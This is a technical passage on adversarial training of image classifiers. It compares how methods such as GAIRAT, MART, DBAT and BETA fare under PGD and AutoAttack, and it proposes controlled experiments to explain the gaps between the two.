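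On adversarial interpolation, better starting points alone were enough to find many of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. A 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss, left 73.12% accuracy. Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) also uses a margin loss, but it first moves the image so that its logits change in a random direction. It left 50.85%. ODI used the same number and size of steps as PGD, so ordinary gradient steps could find many of the missed examples.

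### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

GAIRAT leaves the labels alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example, so training should concentrate on images near the class boundary. They estimate an image's distance from the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it. If the attack takes $K$ steps in total, the image's loss gets the weight

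$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big],$$

which the method then rescales within each batch. The constant $\lambda$ shifts the point at which the weight falls. With $\lambda=0$ and ten steps, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies from the start, 0.5 for one that survives five steps and 0.00005 for one that survives all ten. The last image therefore has practically no influence on training. GAIRAT uses equal weights early in training, when $\kappa$ says little about the distance to the boundary.

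The method appeared to work well. At the best checkpoint, a wide residual network had 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% with standard adversarial training, and lost only about one point of natural accuracy.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) then ran PGD again, multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. The table gives accuracies at the end of training. The longer attack uses five restarts of 40 steps.

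| Training | PGD, 20 steps | With logits × 10 | Longer PGD | With logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The results without scaling come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, while Hitaj and colleagues ran the scaled attacks on a public standard network and a GAIRAT network they had retrained. Some of each difference may therefore come from using different networks. But Hitaj and colleagues also tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100 and found the same pattern, with PGD strongest against standard training at a multiplier of 1 and against GAIRAT at 10.

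Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this network, so its PGD-AutoAttack gap is unknown, but the scaled attack shows that 20-step PGD overestimated GAIRAT's robustness by about 10 points. They mention 59% accuracy under AutoAttack for a GAIRAT network trained with additional images. Ma and colleagues measured 59.56% for a network trained with additional unlabelled images but without GAIRAT's weights. The weights therefore seem to have added little or no robustness under AutoAttack, although the two networks may differ in other ways.

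### Why multiplying the logits helps or hurts PGD

Dividing the logits made PGD stronger against the defence with vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein studied, whereas multiplying them makes it stronger against GAIRAT. One example can explain both effects. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 1.0, the nearest wrong class 0.8 and each of the other eight 0. The table shows the weight of each logit's gradient in the cross-entropy gradient, computed in single precision, as is common in deep learning.

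| Logits multiplied by | True class | Nearest wrong class | Other eight together | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 | −0.2 |
| 10 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Without scaling, the eight distant classes get 78% of the weight on wrong classes, so much of each PGD update goes to raising logits that are unlikely to overtake the true class's. With a multiplier of 10, the nearest wrong class gets over 99% of that weight, and the attack behaves as if it used a margin loss. At 100, the true class's coefficient rounds to zero, and at 1,000 all the coefficients do, much as in the defence that Croce and Hein studied. Attacks that use the DLR loss don't require searching for a good multiplier.

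Hitaj and colleagues attribute their result to gradient masking and say that scaling restores stronger gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a stronger gradient makes no difference. A change in the gradient's direction seems a better explanation. The results for standard training fit this explanation. Scaling by 10 raised accuracy there to 52.61%, much as switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini-Wagner margin loss raised it from 45.32% to 51.49% on the standard network that Ma and colleagues tested.

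Small margins make the direction especially important. Suppose that an attack on the same image can reach two points, A and B:

| Point | True class | Nearest wrong class | Each other class | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, logits × 10 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.56 | 0.13 | correct |
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.06 | 0.57 | correct |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.68 | 1.31 | wrong |

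Ordinary cross-entropy is higher at A, where the true class still leads by 0.1. The margin loss and the scaled cross-entropy are higher at B, where the prediction is wrong.

GAIRAT's weights could leave many images that are classified correctly under the training attack's loss but fail under a loss that concentrates on the nearest wrong class. Once an image survives all ten steps of the training attack, its weight falls almost to zero, so training does little to widen its margin. Cross-entropy is already slightly mismatched with the attacker's goal of causing misclassification, and this weighting would make the mismatch worse. That would also explain why 200 small steps of PGD barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, since extra steps don't help when the attack maximizes the wrong loss. Comparing the margins of images with high and low weights would test this explanation directly.

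### MART's smaller gap

Yisen Wang, Zou and colleagues published MART in 2020. It has a term like the one in TRADES, but weights it by how unsure the network is about the clean image:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(x',y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

The first term, boosted cross-entropy, adds a penalty on the most likely wrong class to the usual cross-entropy at the PGD example $x'$. The KL term gets a tenth of its full weight if the network gives a clean image's true class a probability of 0.9, and eight tenths if that probability is 0.2. Unlike GAIRAT, MART never removes an image from training, because the first term always has its full weight.

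*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* compares MART with standard adversarial training on a small residual network. PGD took 100 steps, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.92 | 50.34 | 46.74 | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.93 | 52.83 | 46.70 | 6.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 56.56 | 28.71 | 25.02 | 3.69 |
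| CIFAR-100 | MART | 49.83 | 30.31 | 25.00 | 5.31 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 46.32 | 21.52 | 17.07 | 4.45 |
| TinyImageNet | MART | 39.70 | 22.79 | 17.18 | 5.61 |

MART raises PGD accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points but changes AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.11 points, so the apparent robustness gain in these tests exists only under PGD. It also lowers natural accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

Ma and colleagues tested a wider MART network and found that its accuracy fell from 55.84% under PGD to 50.94% under AutoAttack, a gap of 4.90 points. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 52.90%, and trying nine target classes lowered it to 50.95%. Gradient-based attacks therefore succeed on almost every example that AutoAttack does, which is evidence against severe gradient masking.

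The change of loss only partly explains MART's lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss, left MART with 56.09% accuracy, slightly more than PGD with cross-entropy did. APGD also starts with much larger steps, which may help it leave the region where an attack using a margin loss and small steps gets stuck.

### Whether later methods closed the gap

The MART figures from *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* appear in its 2025 revision, so five years of better training practice had not removed MART's extra gap. In 2023, Kanai and colleagues proposed SOVR, a more promising approach. SOVR trains important images with a loss that compares the true class with all the others, rather than only giving those images more weight. The aim is to widen their logit margins, which addresses the weakness that the scaled attack exposed in GAIRAT.

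*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* compares SOVR's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of other methods, but we would also need their accuracy under PGD to tell whether SOVR has a smaller gap between the two. A useful reweighting method would also need to be more accurate under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training.

### The training attack or the outer loss

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain GAIRAT's weakness in almost the same way as Levi and Kontorovich explain DBAT's. They write that GAIRAT defends well against PGD because it trains on PGD attacks, but that a defence trained on one attack can't be expected to resist all others. The scaled attack contradicts this explanation because it is still PGD, with the same kind of steps and the same limit, and differs only in how it computes the loss. Standard adversarial training also uses PGD examples, yet scaling makes the attack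 on it weaker.

For GAIRAT and MART, the outer loss is therefore the more likely source of the extra gap. The evidence is strongest for smoothed labels, because Ma and colleagues compared networks trained with and without them. The cause is less clear for CAT, which changes both the labels and the size of the training perturbations. Training CAT once with individual perturbation limits and ordinary labels, and once with a fixed limit and softened labels, would separate the two effects.

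The training attack may still contribute in GAIRAT, because it determines the weights. A high $\kappa$ can mean that an image is far from the boundary, or that PGD is bad at finding adversarial examples near the image. GAIRAT nearly stops training on the image in both cases, so training is least likely to correct the errors that PGD misses. Computing $\kappa$ with a targeted margin attack, while leaving the training examples unchanged, would show how much of the gap comes from using PGD to set the weights.

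## Changing the training attack to see whether the gap closes

Most of the comparisons so far involve defences that differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute a gap to one feature. Retraining the same defence with a different training attack is a more direct test. If DBAT's adversarial classes are oriented towards PGD, training on more varied examples, or on examples closer to AutoAttack's, should raise AutoAttack accuracy towards PGD accuracy. Several groups have run such experiments, although most aimed to make a network more robust rather than to test an explanation of the gap.

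### Two ways for a gap to shrink

The gap shrinks if AutoAttack accuracy rises or PGD accuracy falls. Suppose a network has 55% accuracy under PGD and 40% under AutoAttack. If retraining changes these figures to 55% and 50%, the gap falls from 15 points to 5, and AutoAttack breaks ten fewer images in every hundred. If retraining changes them to 45% and 40%, the gap also falls to 5 points, but only because PGD now finds more of the network's errors, which gives no evidence that the retrained network is more robust than the original.

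The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can grow while both accuracies improve. Pang and colleagues varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, without changing the training attack. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised PGD accuracy from 49.45% to 56.60% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%. The gap grew from 3.0 to 4.4 points, so an experiment on the training attack needs to report both accuracies as well as the gap.

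### Three choices of PGD target in DBAT

Levi and Kontorovich trained DBAT on CIFAR-10 with three versions of L-infinity PGD. One targets a random class, as in their main experiments, another targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and the third is untargeted. AutoAttack accounted for the merging rule in each case.

| Training attack | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
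|---|---|---|
| PGD, least likely target | 95.67 | 34.42 |
| PGD, random target | 95.01 | 40.08 |
| PGD, untargeted | 92.18 | 44.13 |

The choice of target changes AutoAttack accuracy by almost 10 points, even though every network trained on L-infinity PGD. It adds almost no computation to training, because the attack needs no extra steps. Untargeted training gave the highest accuracy, which fits the hypothesis a little poorly, because AutoAttack includes a targeted version of PGD and targeted training examples might seem closer to AutoAttack's.

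The gap is unknown for two of the three networks, because Levi and Kontorovich give PGD accuracy only for the one trained with random targets. Untargeted training narrowed the gap from 14.5 to 10.5 points if it left PGD accuracy at 54.61%, but didn't change the gap if it raised PGD accuracy to 58.66%.

Natural accuracy also changed, in the opposite direction to AutoAttack accuracy. Levi and Kontorovich produced similar changes with the same attack by varying the weight of the perturbed copies in the training loss. With half the usual weight and random targets, natural accuracy was 95.70% and AutoAttack accuracy was 34.56%, almost the same as with least likely targets. With eight times the usual weight, the figures were 92.56% and 45.91%, both better than with untargeted PGD. The choice of target may therefore just move the network along the same trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness.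 To support the hypothesis, a new training attack would have to produce a result that changing the weight can't.

The untargeted attack may also have pushed images into their own adversarial classes, which would complicate its result. Levi and Kontorovich suggest preventing this by merging the classes during the attack, but they don't say whether they did so for this network. If they didn't, a better untargeted attack might improve the result.

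### Random targets in standard training and TRADES

Levi and Kontorovich also tried random targets in two methods without adversarial classes. In standard adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 5.58 points to 45.94%, and natural accuracy rose by almost 3 points. In TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.76 points to 52.32%, and natural accuracy rose by 1.07 points. The TRADES comparison is less reliable because the 53.08% baseline probably comes from the published network rather than one they trained. TRADES also normally uses an untargeted KL attack, so adding targets probably changed the attack's objective too.

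Robustness probably drops in standard training because PGD aimed at one random class is a weak attack, as the DUCAT experiments showed. Weaker training examples would also explain the higher natural accuracy. Pang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they stopped the training attack early.

AutoAttack accuracy is 11.44 points lower for DBAT than for standard adversarial training. Changing the training attack from untargeted PGD to PGD with random targets lowers accuracy by 5.58 points with ordinary labels and 4.05 points with DBAT's labels. Random targets therefore account for between a third and a half of the difference, depending on which labels we use. Adversarial classes and DBAT's other features account for the rest.

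DBAT's extra gap can't be split the same way, because nobody seems to have measured PGD accuracy for standard training with random targets or for DBAT with untargeted PGD.

### Cross-entropy, KL and margin losses in training

The training attack's loss is easier to study because some researchers have published results under both weak and strong attacks. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that most forms of adversarial training search for examples with either cross-entropy or KL divergence. AutoAttack's APGD-T uses a margin-type loss, so training with a margin loss should produce examples closer to AutoAttack's.

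In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with all three losses in the attack. They combined each attack loss with the outer loss of standard adversarial training and with that of TRADES. The training attack always took ten steps of 2/255.

They then tested the networks with 40-step PGD using a margin loss, and with a stronger combination of APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, and MultiTargeted, which aims at different wrong classes in turn. This combination omits FAB and Square, but on two published networks its results were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. The last column of the table shows the gap for networks that also trained on 500,000 additional images.

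| Outer loss | Loss in training attack | Natural accuracy | PGD | Combined attacks | Gap | Gap with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 | 3.05 |
| Standard | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 | 2.60 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 | 2.27 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
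| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 | 3.55 |

In standard training, changing from cross-entropy to KL shrinks the gap by about a point but makes the network less robust under both tests. The gap shrinks only because PGD accuracy falls by 3.2 points, while accuracy under the combined attacks falls by 2.3.

In TRADES, switching the training attack from KL to cross-entropy gave a more useful improvement because it raised accuracy under the combined attacks by 0.85 points. PGD accuracy rose less, so the gap shrank by half a point. Li and colleagues made the same switch to eliminate unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100. With the extra images, however, KL gave both the smaller gap and the higher accuracy under the combined attacks (59.45%, against 58.98% for cross-entropy).

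Margin training widened the gap in every comparison. Without the extra images, it raised PGD accuracy by 0.85 points but lowered accuracy under the combined attacks by 2.01 points. With them, PGD accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under the combined attacks fell by 3.23 points. These drops are much larger than the variation between runs. When Gowal and colleagues trained the cross-entropy version ten times, accuracy under the combined attacks had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, both with and without the extra images.

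This is some of the better evidence that a network can specialise in resisting its training attack. The PGD test uses the same kind of loss as the margin training attack, so a network that had specialised in this way would do well under that test and worse under a more varied set of attacks. Gowal and colleagues instead read the wider gap as a sign of gradient masking. The combined attacks all use gradients, so gradients can still be used to find many of the examples that PGD missed, but mild masking could produce the same figures. A PGD test with cross-entropy would help to decide between the two explanations, because it should expose errors that margin PGD missed if the network had specialised in resisting margin-loss attacks.

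Using a margin loss in training lowered accuracy under the strong attacks, even though a margin loss is more similar to AutoAttack's DLR loss than cross-entropy is. This is also evidence against the idea that making training examples more like AutoAttack's must raise AutoAttack accuracy.

Changing the loss in the attack adds no steps, so the six methods need about the same computation. Training one of these networks without extra images took about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores. Gowal and colleagues also tried training with more than ten attack steps and found no significant improvement, so running the same kind of attack for longer doesn't seem to help ordinary networks much.

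Training with wider perturbation limits of 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, while still testing at 8/255, raised accuracy under the combined attacks slightly, from 50.80% to 51.65% and 51.81% respectively. Gowal and colleagues don't report PGD accuracy for these two networks, so the change in their gaps is unknown.

### Training on the best of several targeted attacks

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained networks against a margin attack that tries every wrong class. They argue that attacker and defender should use different losses. A defender can safely minimise cross-entropy, because a low enough value guarantees a correct prediction, but an attacker who maximises it isn't guaranteed to cause an error.

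They give an example in which even a perfect search fails. A classifier takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its logits for three classes are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8.

| Point | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | correct |
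| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
| Highest margin, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

Maximising cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit as far as possible but leaves the two wrong classes tied below it. Maximising the margin for the third class gives up part of that reduction to raise the third logit. This classifier is linear, so misleading gradients can't explain the failure, which comes entirely from the attack's objective.

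Robey and colleagues' best targeted attack (BETA) searches the perturbation set for the point with the highest margin $z_j-z_y$ for each wrong class $j$. It keeps the point with the highest margin across these classes, and the network trains on that point with ordinary cross-entropy. As a test attack on nine strong CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps per class gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time on average. Training on BETA is therefore not far from training on AutoAttack, although the training attack uses fewer steps.

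The next table compares small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, each taken at the checkpoint with the best validation results. Robey and colleagues didn't run the full AutoAttack on these networks, so the gap here is the difference between accuracy under 40-step PGD and accuracy under APGD. BETA's number of gradient steps follows from the nine wrong classes it has to try.

| Training attack | Gradient steps per image | Natural accuracy | PGD | APGD | Gap |
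|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71 | 45.91 | 44.36 | 1.55 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02 | 43.94 | 41.44 | 2.50 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37 | 45.22 | 44.32 | 0.90 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11 | 49.20 | 45.27 | 3.93 |

With ten steps, BETA reduced the gap from 1.55 to 0.90 points, but only because PGD accuracy fell by 0.69 points while APGD accuracy fell by 0.04. With 20 steps, APGD accuracy rose by 0.91 points, but PGD accuracy rose by 3.29, so the gap more than doubled. The network with the smallest gap therefore doesn't have the highest APGD accuracy, and judging these training attacks by the gap alone would lead to the wrong choice.

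The ten-step version has 1.66 points more natural accuracy than PGD training at about the same APGD accuracy, a modest gain for about nine times as many gradient steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work as a chapter, calls BETA training's robustness on CIFAR-10 competitive, which is fair given these figures.

Robey and colleagues also tested each network with ten-step BETA, so we can check whether networks do relatively better against the attack they trained on. The PGD-trained network had 43.64% accuracy under BETA and 44.36% under APGD. All three BETA-trained networks did better under BETA than under APGD, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Specialisation would produce this pattern, but the differences are small, and the TRADES network, which trained on neither attack, also did about a point better under BETA.

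The APGD figures may not be accurate enough to support conclusions from such small differences. At the end of training, the PGD-trained network had 39.45% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 42.62% under APGD, although APGD should be at least about as strong. The MART network's accuracy was also higher under APGD than under PGD. Robey and colleagues don't specify APGD's loss or explain these results.

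BETA helps most late in training. With PGD training, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.91% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% at the last, a decline known as robust overfitting. With ten-step BETA, accuracy fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. Robust overfitting concerns the difference between training images and new images, so preventing it doesn't show that BETA reduces overfitting to a particular attack.

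### Training on APGD or AutoAttack

Training on APGD directly is practical. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that does this and picks a norm, such as L-infinity or L1, at random for each batch of images. Comparing a network trained this way with one trained on L-infinity PGD would not isolate the effect of APGD, because the perturbation sets differ as well as the search method.

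Training on the complete AutoAttack would take far longer, because the attack makes up to about 7,000 passes through the network per image, compared with ten for the usual training attack. At that rate, a network that Gowal and colleagues trained in an hour and a half would take more than a month. Stopping at the first successful attack would save much of this time, but not on robust images, which go through every attack.

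AutoAttack's output also has drawbacks for training, because AutoAttack is designed to test whether a perturbation can make the model misclassify an image, not to find the worst point in the perturbation set. FAB, for example, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. If an image survives all four attacks, there is no adversarial example to train on, so the defender would need another rule for choosing a point. BETA avoids this problem because it always returns the highest-margin point it has found.

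### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Gowal and Robey each changed the training attack in networks with gaps of only 1.5 to 3 points, so neither experiment could have shown a large reduction. The DBAT experiment started with a gap of 14.5 points, but PGD accuracy is missing for the other two networks. The obvious next step is to train DBAT on a stronger attack such as BETA and measure accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. The training attack would have to target the merged prediction to avoid the objective mismatch that misdirected AutoAttack on DUCAT.

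The stronger attack would also need a control that uses the same amount of computation. If DBAT trained on ten-step BETA did better under AutoAttack, the cause could be the different kind of search or the 90 gradient steps. A second DBAT network could train on PGD with nine random restarts of ten steps, keeping the most harmful result. If both networks improved equally, the original training attack was too weak. The hypothesis would gain support only if BETA helped considerably more than PGD with restarts.

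Everything else about training would have to stay the same, including the outer loss and weight decay. An outer loss can create a large gap by itself. Gowal and colleagues found that one large MART network fell from 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under their combined attacks. When training DBAT, Levi and Kontorovich also average the network's weights over time and hide a small square of each training image. These two additions have nothing to do with DBAT's classes, but together they contribute 3.55 points of AutoAttack accuracy, so they would have to stay the same too.

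Natural accuracy can't be fixed in advance, but the experimenter can train each version with several weights on the perturbed copies and compare networks with similar natural accuracy. It would also be important not to choose the final checkpoint by its PGD accuracy, because that favours checkpoints where PGD happens to miss adversarial examples. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a difference comes from the attack or from one unusual run.

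A crossed design would give the clearest answer. The experimenter would train one group of DBAT networks on PGD and another on BETA, then test both groups with PGD, BETA and AutoAttack. A stronger training attack should improve accuracy under all three. If the networks instead specialise, each group's accuracy relative to the other's should be highest against the attack it trained on.
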